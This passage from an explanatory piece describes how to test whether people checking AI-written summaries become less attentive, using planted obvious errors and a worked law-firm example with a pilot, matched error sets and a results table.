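Obvious errors are a good test of whether people are paying attention. Suppose readers keep their skill but start accepting one item in ten without reading it. Their detection of obvious errors falls by 10 points, from 98% to 88%, while their detection of plausible errors falls by 6 points, from 60% to 54%. The larger fall is also easier to distinguish from chance, because readers who pay attention rarely miss an obvious error. The unfilled placeholders in the NeurIPS papers were informative for the same reason.

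Experts rarely dispute that an obvious error is wrong. A reader who accepts a summary that dates the start of the First World War to 1814 has missed an error, but a reader who accepts a debatable diagnosis may simply disagree with the researcher. Obvious errors are also easier to prepare, since almost anyone can write and check a wrong date, while a believable mistake about a drug or a court decision takes an expert's time.

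Even a flawed set of errors can help compare people. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that screeners who catch more planted threats also do better on a certification test. They advise airports to keep planting some threats among loose items in trays, where threats are often easy to see, so that screeners keep paying attention to those trays.

A clear fall in the detection of obvious errors therefore deserves attention, although it may come from carelessness rather than lost skill.

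### Building a set of errors

Suppose a law firm uses AI to summarise court judgments and wants to know whether its 100 lawyers become worse at checking the summaries over a year. It should start with the AI's real errors, so two experienced lawyers compare 600 randomly chosen summaries with the judgments instead of relying on errors that colleagues have reported. They find one error in each of 60 summaries. Ten have an obviously wrong name or date, 30 misstate what the court decided, and 20 leave out an important exception.

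The two lawyers then grade each error on the five dimensions of subtlety and, separately, on severity. Phishing researchers can use an existing scale for this step. *Does Phishing Training Work?*, which describes a trial with about 4,000 employees, grades its emails with the Phish Scale from NIST, the US standards agency. There seems to be no equally established scale for AI errors, so the firm needs a pilot to check the grades.

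In the pilot, 50 lawyers from another firm, with similar training and experience of AI, check the faulty summaries, mixed with correct ones. They catch 96% of the wrong names and dates, 60% of the misstated decisions and 35% of the missing exceptions. Fan and Chang rewrote errors if people in their pilot caught more than 90% or fewer than 10% of that kind. The law firm keeps its wrong names and dates to check whether people are paying attention, but doesn't use them to measure legal skill.

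The firm divides the errors into two matched sets and gives half the lawyers one set first and half the other. In each test, a lawyer gets ten summaries a week for 12 weeks, mixed in with ordinary work. Of these 120 summaries, 12 contain errors, the same share as in the original sample. The firm tells the lawyers in advance that some summaries are tests, makes sure none reaches a client, and gives no corrections until the second test is over.

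The firm reports the results separately for each kind of error:

| Kind of summary | Number per lawyer | Flagged in the first test | Flagged a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or date | 2 | 96% | 94% |
| Misstated decision | 6 | 60% | 45% |
| Missing exception | 4 | 35% | 33% |
| All summaries with errors | 12 | 58% | 49% |
| Correct summaries | 108 | 10% | 10% |

Nearly all of the decline is in spotting misstated decisions. Each test included 600 judgments of these errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 15-point fall, but it could easily explain the two-point falls in the other rows. The steady false-alarm rate suggests that the lawyers haven't simply become more trusting. If the firm had tested only wrong names and dates, it would have found no clear change. To show that using AI caused the decline, the firm would still need a comparison group without AI.

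Separate results also remain useful if the AI changes. Suppose a new model stops getting names and dates wrong, and three-quarters of its errors are misstated decisions. If each type of error is as hard to spot as it was with the old model, the same lawyers' overall detection rate would have fallen by about 12 points over the year instead of 8 or 9. If the new model's misstatements are more believable, the firm will have to run another pilot.
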